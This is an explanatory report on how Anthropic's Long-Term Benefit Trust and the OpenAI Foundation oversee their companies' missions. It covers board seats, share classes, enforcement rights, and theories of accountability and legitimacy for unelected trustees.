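# Accountability and legitimacy of the unelected trustees who oversee AI company missions

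## Which bodies guard AI company missions, and what can they do?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each have a small group of people responsible for keeping the company to a public mission. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose members elect a majority of the company's directors. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), a nonprofit whose board appoints every director of the operating company. Neither the public nor ordinary shareholders vote for the members of either body. Strictly speaking, only Anthropic's are trustees, since the Foundation's are directors of a charity. This report calls both groups trustees because both hold power over a company for the sake of its mission.

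Fifteen people held these positions in November 2026, four at the Trust and eleven at the Foundation. The companies they oversee involve very large sums of money. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or roughly $94 billion. The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

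### Why a company would want such a body

In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board hires and supervises the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Shareholders can also remove directors and sue them for breach of duty. Companies often pay directors partly in stock, which ties the directors' own wealth to the share price. Anthropic started from this arrangement when it explained the Trust in 2023. Only shareholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, so all the pressure on directors comes from shareholders, even if the law lets directors consider other interests.

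A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and the benefit in its charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, is also a public benefit corporation, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits everyone.

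Directors of a public benefit corporation still face pressure from shareholders. If they hold back a profitable model because its safety tests look bad, they have good legal protection for that choice, but the shareholders can vote them out and elect people who will release the model. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that this corporate form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public.

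Anthropic justified going further by pointing to externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot charge for the harm it suffers. Anthropic expected AI to produce unusually large externalities, from security risks to economic disruption, and expected law to lag behind them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement for the company, likewise argues that outside laws and norms did not yet constrain AI developers as they constrain makers of other powerful technologies.

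Anthropic thought its mission and profit mostly support each other, because revenue pays for the frontier models its safety research depends on. It expected the Trust to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions. The Trust was meant for rare, high-stakes cases, such as whether leadership has an incentive to test a model properly for catastrophic risks when a rival is about to launch first. For those cases, the founders wanted what they called a different kind of stockholder, one with votes but no financial stake.

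### Anthropic: four seats for the Trust, three for the founders

The Trust is a purpose trust, which means it serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, a trustee manages property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustee neglects them. Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust's purpose mirrors Anthropic's own, so the trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission.

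This trust's only property is a single Class T share. In the preliminary prospectus of October 26, part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says the share lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder business. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that it has no expiry date. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the majority at four of seven seats, one of them subject to an additional approval requirement. Zinner's newsletter credits a bot as co-author, which is a reason for some caution, but the count matches one that the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, made from the company's charter before the listing.

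There are five seats for trustees, who serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. When a seat falls vacant, the sitting trustees fill it by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. A body that chooses its own members is called a self-perpetuating board. Morley and colleagues compare the method to that of a nonprofit hospital. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have chosen new ones since.

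Anthropic's trust currently has four members and one vacancy, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat has been open since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left for an executive job at Anthropic.

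*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing expressly denies the four trustees authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. They advise the board and the executives. The company must notify them before taking certain actions, including, according to loops, transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Under the 2023 agreement, they can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential data.

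None of this lets a trustee stop a model release. A trustee who thought a release reckless would first have to persuade a majority of the Trust. The Trust could then press its directors to act and replace those who refused. The new directors, if they voted together, could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This power is strong but slow, and it depends on the Trust having its board seats filled. On October 7, 2026, by loops' count, the Trust had three directors in place: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since May. Investors and founders also had three directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The Trust had therefore not used its right to a majority for some months.

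The general shareholder vote fills the other three seats, and the listing introduced a single Class F share that controls this vote. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and, like Class T, has no claim on profits. New stock does not dilute it. The founders therefore decide all three seats and nearly everything else that shareholders vote on. Members of the public bought Class A shares, which together carry the remaining 49.9 percent. Anthropic tells these buyers in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. Amazon and Google, with 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock by Zinner's figures, hold a class with no general vote.

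According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share's votes follow the split among Class A holders if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, and the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, the public shareholders would decide the three seats, and the Trust would keep its four. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026. This would slow any attempt to change the board by election.

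So two closed groups, four trustees and seven founders, now choose the entire board. They are formally separate but connected through the board's nominating committee. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, KSL reports. The trustees notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee, but nothing in the filings lets it veto the appointment.

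Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees, who have their own share class for certain limited matters. The original design similarly let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as they hold Class F and the Trust to run it afterwards. He also complains that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. Its membership partly supports this complaint, since Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants in trustees, but none of the current four made a career in it.

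### OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the whole board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the Group's stock, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. According to EconoTimes, the Foundation's stock was worth about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion.

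The Foundation's large stake in OpenAI distinguishes it from the Trust, which owns nothing of value. OpenAI argues that the stake gives the Foundation more money for charity if the company succeeds. Critics see the stake as a temptation. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition opposed to the original plan, warns that a warrant with a fifteen-year deadline rewards speed where the public might prefer caution.

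On paper, the Foundation has more control over the board than the Trust does. It appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time. But Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that the Group's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worries that investors could use this power against directors who take the mission more seriously than investors would like.

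If the two-thirds threshold counts all shares and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, the other shareholders need 67 of the remaining 74 points, or about nine in ten of their shares. At the October 2025 proportions, Microsoft could have blocked such a vote alone. Later share sales will have shifted these figures, but the other shareholders would still need to be nearly unanimous to remove anyone, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

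Unlike the Trust, the Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board that oversees safety practice across OpenAI. The committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When the Group's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. On other questions, such as lobbying, they can balance the two. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the committee is a safety and risk committee of the company's own board, with Narasimhan and Liddell, both Trust appointees, as its members in October 2026.

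The weak point in OpenAI's chain is that the people at the top and the people one step down are mostly the same. The Foundation's board fills its own seats, as the Trust does. In late 2026 it had eleven members:

- Nine sit on the Group's board as well: Bret Taylor, who chairs both, Sam Altman, the Group's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince.
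- Two have a vote only at the Foundation: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano.

Three of the eleven are new. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointments of Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, head of the bank BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interpreted the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing that could come in 2027. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the Trust's first five trustees, joined in September. The settlement with the attorneys general required a second director to serve only the nonprofit, and his arrival met that condition about six weeks before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing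 control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he had joined because the company could reduce that risk if it rose to the occasion.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and the business moving together. This argument has some merit, because directors who know the business from inside don't depend on what managers choose to tell a separate charity. But the Foundation needs six of its board's eleven votes to replace one of the Group's directors, so the two members who serve only the nonprofit would have to win four more votes from the nine who are also directors of the Group. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if the shared directors came to put the company first, the power to appoint and dismiss would mean almost nothing. A year later, *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by another group of critics, judged that the company had met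 the minimum requirement for nonprofit control but missed its intent. Nonprofit directors have acted against management once, in November 2023, when OpenAI's board at the time dismissed Altman, who was back within days.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mission body | The Trust: five places, four filled | The Foundation: eleven directors |
| Who chooses its members | Sitting trustees | Sitting directors |
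| Company directors it appoints | Four of seven | All |
| Who decides the other seats | Founders, with 50.1% of the general vote | No other seats |
| Members who also sit on the company's board | None | Nine of eleven |
| Direct power to halt a release | No | Yes, through the safety committee |
| Financial stake in the company | None | 26% in October 2025, plus a warrant |

### Developers without trustees, and the question that remains

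Most leading AI developers have no such body. Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok, answer to shareholders, and DeepSeek in China answers to its owners. At Google's parent company and at Meta, the founders have extra votes per share and can outvote all other shareholders. This matters when judging the Trust and the Foundation, because the realistic alternative to a few unelected trustees is often control by one or two founders, who are also unelected.

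The founders' argument about externalities, if sound, is a reason not to leave the decisions to shareholders alone, but it doesn't justify giving them to Shah, Bernanke or Taylor in particular. It leaves open who can correct the trustees when they keep a bad director, dismiss a good one, or fail to act when they should. Shareholders do this in an ordinary company, but both structures deliberately weaken them, so someone else would have to do it. It also leaves open what right the trustees have to act for everyone else, since both missions name humanity as the beneficiary but the public had no part in choosing these fifteen people.

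Making trustees accountable may not make them legitimate, or the reverse. If the founders could dismiss any trustee at will, the trustees would be accountable to them but would have no better claim to speak for the public than they have now. If the public elected a trustee for life, she would have that claim, at least at the start, but nobody could correct her afterwards.

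## What would make an unelected trustee accountable or legitimate?

Political scientists have argued for decades about what accountability and legitimacy mean, mostly with the European Union, central banks and lenders such as the World Bank in mind. In all of these, unelected officials make decisions that affect millions of people. The arguments apply fairly well to the Trust and the Foundation. The one large difference is that private founders, rather than governments, created them.

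Suppose five trustees can replace most of the directors of an AI company. The company's safety team reports that a new model gives real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus, and it asks for two more months of testing. A competitor is about to launch, and the board votes to release the model now. The trustees read the safety team's report, meet twice, leave the directors in place, and publish nothing. A year later no disaster has happened, and nobody can tell whether the directors judged well or got lucky.

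### Accountability: who can question the trustees?

Mark Bovens writes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that accountability is hard to define because nobody can be against it. He defines it narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

In the invented case, the trustees are the directors' forum. They can call the directors in, question them, judge their answers and dismiss them. The trustees chose to dismiss nobody, perhaps because they were lenient, but the directors were still accountable because Bovens requires only the possibility of a sanction.

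If the trustees are the actor, they need a forum, which for Bovens means a particular person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. Both real missions name humanity as the beneficiary, but humanity is not a particular person or body that can hold a hearing. The trustees must also be obliged to appear before the forum, either by a rule or by strong social pressure, so an interview they give voluntarily doesn't qualify.

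Next, the trustees have to explain and justify what they did. They would need to say which of the safety team's findings they doubted and why a two-month delay seemed worse than the risk. A statement that they take safety seriously would only be publicity. It is harder to get an explanation when trustees leave everyone in place, because there is no event for anybody to ask about. If they dismiss a director, they have to tell at least that director, and the news usually gets out. The release itself would therefore have to trigger the duty to explain, whether or not the trustees act.

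For Bovens, the forum must then be able to ask questions and reach a verdict. Even a frank, detailed account on the trustees' website would only be transparency, which helps a forum but can't replace one, because nobody in particular has to read the account or can press for a better answer. Bovens classes consulting a panel of citizens before a decision as participation, not accountability, because accountability concerns past conduct.

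He is less strict about consequences. They can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity, which wrecked the career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, may expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. So a newspaper could hold the trustees to account in a rough way if it learned that the safety report existed, obtained it and put hard questions to them. The trustees would also have to feel they had to answer, as people with distinguished careers outside the company often would.

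Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add that both sides have to accept the standard of judgement and the judge's right to apply it. They also distinguish accountability, such as impeachment for past conduct, from checks and balances, such as an American president's power to veto a bill before it becomes law. By this distinction, the power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release is a check, and the Trust's power to replace directors is mainly a form of accountability. If a harm can't be undone, a later penalty is useful only to the extent that fear of it changes what directors do beforehand.

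Grant and Keohane mainly ask who has the right to hold the powerful accountable. Under what they call the delegation model, it is the people who handed over the power, and under the participation model, it is the people affected by how it is used. These groups are the same in a national election but differ at the World Bank. The bank answers to the governments that fund it, and senior officials who badly antagonize the United States, as its chief economist Joseph Stiglitz did, have to resign. Poor people who live with the effects of its loans have no such power over it. The bank is therefore highly accountable, but its critics think it answers to the wrong people.

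On the delegation model, the invented trustees answer to the founders who set up their office. Grant and Keohane don't think this has to mean obedience. In the version they call the trustee model, officials use their own judgment, and those who appointed them ask only whether they stayed within the powers of their office and served its purpose. A judge, for example, does nothing wrong by ruling against the government that appointed her. The trustees could likewise defend an unpopular decision by showing that they weighed the danger and reasonably thought the release served the mission. But founders who wanted the release have little reason to examine that defense closely.

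Under the participation model, the trustee would answer to the people who might catch the virus, which could mean everyone. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys gasoline could claim a place in OPEC's deliberations. They also find no organized global public that could act as the forum. In surveys from 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 percent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. Campaign groups often speak for such a public, but nobody appointed them either, and they make mistakes. In 1995 Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to dump an oil installation at sea with 5,000 tons of oil on board, and later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount.

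Grant and Keohane write that powerful bodies in practice answer to superiors, supervising organizations, funders, courts, markets, peers or public opinion. The hypothetical trustees have no superior or supervising organization. Customers and investors can punish the company by leaving, but this has little effect on the trustees. The trustees therefore answer mainly to courts, one another, public opinion and whoever pays them.

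### Legitimacy by consent, by procedure and by results

Even trustees who answered for everything they did might have no right to the job. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes an institution's right to rule from a widespread belief that it has that right. A poll showing that most people trust Ben Bernanke would be evidence only of the belief.

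The usual grounds for claiming such a right come from research on the European Union. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), Fritz Scharpf divides the arguments into input-oriented and output-oriented. Input means that people have consented, usually through elections, and output means that the government solves their problems. His *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) matches these to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people". Schmidt's *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) adds throughput, the quality of the process between the two, which depends on whether officials work competently, answer for their conduct, disclose information and listen to outsiders.

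Schmidt argues that good results and strong consent can each make up for weakness in the other, but good procedure can't make up for the lack of either. Bad procedure can still damage both. When the European Commission resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracting, the scandal obscured its achievements and gave opponents of the EU another reason to call it undemocratic.

This is a problem for the invented trustees. Shareholders who knew the rules when they bought in have consented in a sense, but the people who might catch the virus haven't. The only result the trustees can point to is a disaster that didn't happen, and it might not have happened anyway. They would have to base their legitimacy on procedure, which they can't do if they publish nothing. Schmidt calls procedure indispensable in bodies of this kind, where voters are remote and results take a long time to show, but she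 thinks it isn't enough on its own.

### Tests for bodies that nobody elected

Buchanan and Keohane wrote for institutions such as the World Trade Organization. They don't demand a worldwide democracy, since no worldwide political community exists to run one, but they don't think the consent of governments is enough either. Their own standard has three parts:

- Democratic governments that respect their citizens' rights give the institution their continuing consent.
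- The institution avoids serious injustice, delivers benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver much better, and behaves as it claims to behave.
- It gives outsiders the information and reasons they need to judge it, and lets them contest its goals and the terms on which it answers, including to whom.

Private trustees lack full government consent, though some have it in part. No legislature set up the Trust. Elected attorneys general negotiated OpenAI's present structure, so the voters of California and Delaware have consented to it indirectly, through several steps. Buchanan and Keohane warn that a long chain of delegation, such as this one, can make the popular will merely nominal.

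The good that trustees do is a more promising basis for their legitimacy. They only have to be better than what would replace them, which for now is mostly control by founders or shareholders. But a trustee who never acts is little better than no trustee, and trustees have rarely acted so far. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive once, and the dismissal was soon reversed. The Trust went months without using its power to appoint a majority of the board.

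Giving reasons is the part that trustees could do tomorrow without anyone's permission. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic inspect it. The refusal alone is enough reason for a buyer to suspect a fault. If the hypothetical trustees remained silent, outsiders would be right to presume against them, however good their private reasons were.

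In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets harder tests for when an elected government may hand power to people it can't easily dismiss. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that expertise doesn't justify it, since experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. A better reason is to protect a promise that politicians would be tempted to break. A government facing an election may want a quick boom and accept the inflation that follows, so it hands control of interest rates to people whose reputations depend on stable prices. The founders make the same kind of case for the Trust, except that the temptation comes from a rival's launch date rather than an election.

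| Tucker's test | Central bank setting interest rates | Private trustee of an AI mission |
|---|---|---|
| The public broadly agrees on the purpose | Yes: few people want high, unstable inflation | Only in part: few people want a catastrophe, but "benefit humanity" covers much more |
| Those who would otherwise decide can't credibly keep the promise | Yes: elections tempt politicians | Yes: profits and rivals tempt owners |
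| The job involves no big choices about values or about who gains and loses | Mostly, if the job stays narrow | Hard to avoid: a release spreads both risks and benefits |
| An elected legislature sets a clear objective that outsiders can monitor | Yes, if the law is well written | No: private founders set a broad one |
| Members deliberate and have one vote each | Yes, where a committee decides | Yes |
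| Members publish principles for using their discretion | Yes, if the law requires it | Yes, if they choose to |
| The legislature can keep, amend or repeal the arrangement | Yes | Only by changing the law that governs private companies |

A clear objective matters partly because it limits what anyone can achieve through appointments. Tucker argues that politicians have little influence over a well-designed agency through their choice of members, because the members have a specific job to do. When the objective is vague, whoever picks the members comes close to picking the policy. "Humanity's long-term benefit" is an extremely vague objective, so the choice of trustees largely determines how much risk the company will take.

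A president nominated Bernanke to chair the Federal Reserve, the Senate confirmed him, and he testified before Congress about objectives that Congress had written. By contrast, the Trust's sitting trustees chose him as a trustee, and the founders' company wrote the Trust's purpose.

Two more of Tucker's points apply closely to AI companies. He complains that banking supervisors run a "trust us" regime, because they insist they can't publish what they know about a bank, so nobody can judge their work until the bank fails. Trustees who read confidential safety tests are in much the same position. Tucker also says that an agency with several missions should have a separate committee for each, and that a majority of each committee's members should serve on no other, so that the most prominent mission doesn't crowd out the rest. By analogy, at least six of the Foundation's eleven directors should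 stay off the board of OpenAI's operating company, but only two do.

### Does a private trustee need a public mandate?

A defender of these arrangements could reply that such tests are for governments. Unlike the World Trade Organization and central banks, trustees don't make rules that bind the public. They help choose a company's directors, as somebody does in every company, and the public isn't expected to elect a carmaker's board. Taking the choice away from the trustees would normally give it to founders or shareholders, who have no public mandate either. The company is still subject to criminal law, product liability and safety regulation, whoever chooses its directors.

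Independence from voters may also be an advantage. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, cite Scharpf's observation that advanced democracies routinely delegate constitutional rulings, criminal prosecution and central banking. Politicians who face voters every few years have reason to favor the short term. National electorates also tend to neglect foreigners, which Buchanan and Keohane consider a deep flaw of democracy as we know it. A trustee with no electorate to please can, in principle, give proper weight to people abroad and people not yet born.

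This is a good argument, and it answers the simple complaint that nobody voted for the trustees. But its appeal to existing law is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for creating the Trust, which was that law would lag behind the harms AI could do. And the courts and central banks in the comparison got their powers from constitutions and legislatures, so elected representatives can change those powers.

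The size of the risk makes the bigger difference. People tolerate unelected company boards partly because most of the harm companies do is limited enough for courts to price and insurers to cover. A pandemic that a model helped to start would kill people who had never used it, and no award of damages could put that right. Shareholders, as Grant and Keohane note, have little reason to object when a company profits by harming others, and the trustees' job is to correct this. But in doing so, the trustees decide how much danger other people will live with, a decision that societies leave to public regulators for nuclear power, aviation and new drugs.

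This reply doesn't apply equally to everything trustees do. When they make a company more careful than the law requires, outsiders may lose a useful or even important product, but they seldom had a right to it. When trustees let a dangerous release stand, they accept a risk on other people's behalf, and for that they need some authority from those people. This is true even if the directors took the risk and the trustees merely failed to stop it, because the company gave the trustees their power to stop such releases and told the public so. The objection would be much weaker if governments set the outer limits on what companies may release, because trustees would then be choosing only within limits set by a public body.

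Philanthropic foundations have faced the same challenge for longer. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich calls them institutional oddities, with low accountability, generous tax subsidies and a donor's preferences fixed in perpetuity. In *Just Giving* he describes big philanthropy as the conversion of private assets into public influence. He still defends foundations on grounds of pluralism, because they fund a diverse range of public goods and so act as a counterweight to government orthodoxy. He also defends them on grounds of discovery, because they can try out social policies over a long time horizon, and their lack of accountability helps them do it. Boston Review published two replies. *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* allows that these benefits may reduce the harm to democracy somewhat. *Money, Power, and Constraint*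 objects that rich individuals are a worse problem, because they don't have to disclose what they do and face fewer limits on lobbying.

The discovery argument supports the OpenAI Foundation's grants, because governments can decline to copy a health program that fails. It supports the Foundation's control of OpenAI much less, because a released model can harm people who would have preferred to stay out of the experiment. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that philanthropy can give the rich outsize influence over public life and put donors in a paternalistic position towards the people they help. On her view, good results alone would not make even the grants legitimate, and trustees who chose wisely for humanity would still be treating everyone else as people to provide for, with no say in the decisions.

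### Who guards the guardians?

Adding an overseer for the trustees raises the question of who oversees the overseer. The Roman poet Juvenal asked this about the guards whom husbands set over their wives. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz treated it as a problem of enforcing rules. If every overseer needs another, no finite number of them is enough.

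One solution is to have the guards watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough, provided that being watched keeps each of them honest. Hurwicz also suggested that voters can act as the top guardians, because they can vote out officials who tolerate corruption. Another of his answers was people he called intervenors, who won't break the rules themselves and have the standing to stop others. Ambition can also help, as in an agency he describes where members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs, until unelected judicial officials with careers to advance set up a sting.

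That agency had many supervisors, but they all shared the money. A circle of three guards can fail in the same way if they agree to split the treasure. Grant and Keohane similarly argue that regulators in informal international networks restrain one another only when their interests differ, and otherwise tend to collude.

AI companies rely heavily on intervenors, appointing respected people and hoping they will act well. OpenAI's overlapping boards make a poor circle because mostly the same people fill two of the positions in it. A circle entirely within the company is also weak if the founders can overrule the trustees, as Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's can with the employees' help, because the trustees are then watched by people they ought to be watching. Those people might punish a trustee for doing the job well, which may be why the invented trustees left the directors alone. A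 stronger circle would include at least one guard from outside the company with different interests, such as a court, a public official or an independent evaluator who can see the same safety tests.

### Six questions for any arrangement

The same six questions apply to a trust, a charity's board or a government with a veto. Good answers to some can conflict with good answers to others, because whatever makes trustees easier to correct usually makes them easier to pressure.

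1. Who appoints the trustees? The vaguer the mission, the more this choice decides.
2. Who can remove them, and on what grounds? Removal for misconduct leaves trustees free to be unpopular. Removal at will puts their power in the hands of whoever can remove them.
3. What can they see? If managers choose which test results reach the trustees, they also shape the trustees' verdict.
4. To whom must they give reasons? The answer should name a body that can ask follow-up questions, and the duty should cover decisions to do nothing.
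5. Who can sue them for neglecting their duty? A legal duty is worth little if nobody has standing, the right to bring the claim to court.
6. What say do affected people have? It could be anything from a chance to comment to a vote on appointments, and someone has to decide who speaks for people outside the company's home country.

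## Who can challenge the trustees in law?

If the trustee of a family trust spends a child's inheritance on himself, the child's guardian can sue him. More than two centuries ago, English judges decided that a private trust with a purpose but no beneficiaries was void, because nobody could ask a court to enforce it. They made an exception for charities, since the attorney general could sue on the Crown's behalf.

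In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities, including the Foundation. The Trust isn't a charity and relies on a Delaware statute that permits trusts for non-charitable purposes. As Morley and colleagues explain, the statute also allows the trust agreement to name who may enforce it. The Trust's designers could therefore decide who would be able to sue the trustees, and everyone they chose has a position or a stake in the company.

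### Who can take Anthropic's trustees to court?

Anthropic released the trust agreement in October 2026 as an exhibit to its registration statement, after leaving it unpublished for its first three years. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it as exhibit 99.1, next to the founders' own agreement. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), four parties can enforce it: the trustees, the company, the founders' company that holds the Class F share, and outside shareholders with a large enough stake. The designers' 2023 account mentioned only the company and long-standing shareholders.

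A trustee who thinks her colleagues have given up on the mission would be the best informed of these challengers, but she would be suing the people who vote each year on whether she stays. Her case would almost certainly go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's trust and company disputes, because the Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow job is to keep the arrangement under that state's law and courts. A serious case there can easily take longer than her one-year term.

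Anthropic has the right to sue the trustees, but its board would normally decide whether to do so, and the Trust elects most of that board. If the trustees neglected their duty by keeping careless directors in office, those same directors would have to approve the lawsuit. The founders don't depend on the Trust in this way and may care about the mission more than anyone, but two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company that the trustees are supposed to watch.

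That leaves outside shareholders. Sharma reports that, to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10 percent of the voting power of the agreement's "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for a year, and must keep it until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own.

Very few investors could meet this test. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, but their shares probably don't count because they belong to a class with no general vote. If all the other shares count, 10 percent of them would be worth about $108 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported before the listing. Investors paid less than that for all the shares sold in the public offering combined. A group that assembled such a stake in November 2026 couldn't sue until November 2027, and it would lose its case if members sold enough shares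 to take its stake below 10 percent.

The 2023 account described the test as a share of the company's equity, not of its votes. If that wording was exact, the change shut out Amazon and Google, the two outside investors most likely to meet an equity test. Both are also large suppliers of computing power to Anthropic and have their own commercial interests, so excluding them may not harm the mission.

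### What could a court make the trustees do?

A right to enforce the Trust is much narrower than a right to control it. Someone who enforces a trust can only ask a judge to make the trustees follow the agreement, and can't tell them whom to appoint. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from 2024, nonetheless quoted the enforcement clause as one reason to suspect that shareholders could get their way.

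The trustees' main duty is to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission. They must also consult the company on certain matters and consider the views of its directors and chief executive before choosing a new trustee. A judge could establish fairly quickly whether the trustees had consulted the chief executive, but would find it far harder to rule that they had failed humanity by leaving a director in place.

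The Trust's purpose covers both profit and safety, and the outsiders who can sue are large investors. An investor with $100 billion in Anthropic has more reason to complain that the trustees were too cautious than that they were too lax. She could present either complaint as a defense of the Trust's purpose.

Delaware law also lets a trust agreement protect trustees to an unusual degree. The agreement can reduce their duties and excuse them from paying for almost any mistake, even a reckless one, but not for wilful misconduct. Lawyers often write such protection into trusts. It makes some sense for unpaid or modestly paid trustees who oversee a company worth more than a trillion dollars, since few people would take the job if one error could ruin them. But where an agreement protects trustees as fully as the law allows, the most a challenger can realistically win is a court order requiring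 them to behave differently.

A trustee ordinarily loses her seat when her colleagues do not renew her term. Morley and colleagues say the terms are short so that trustees frequently reevaluate one another. Delaware's trust statute also allows the Court of Chancery to remove a trustee for a breach of trust, for unfitness, or because quarrels among the trustees are interfering with their work. Normally, only the trust's creator, another trustee or a beneficiary can ask the court to do this. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the request would probably have to come from the company or from inside the Trust.

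The hypothetical trustees who did not replace the directors after the virus warning would have an easy defense. They read the report and deliberated, and the agreement let them replace directors without saying when they had to. An investor with 10 percent of the votes would need evidence of something worse, such as trustees who never opened the report or who kept quiet in return for jobs at the company.

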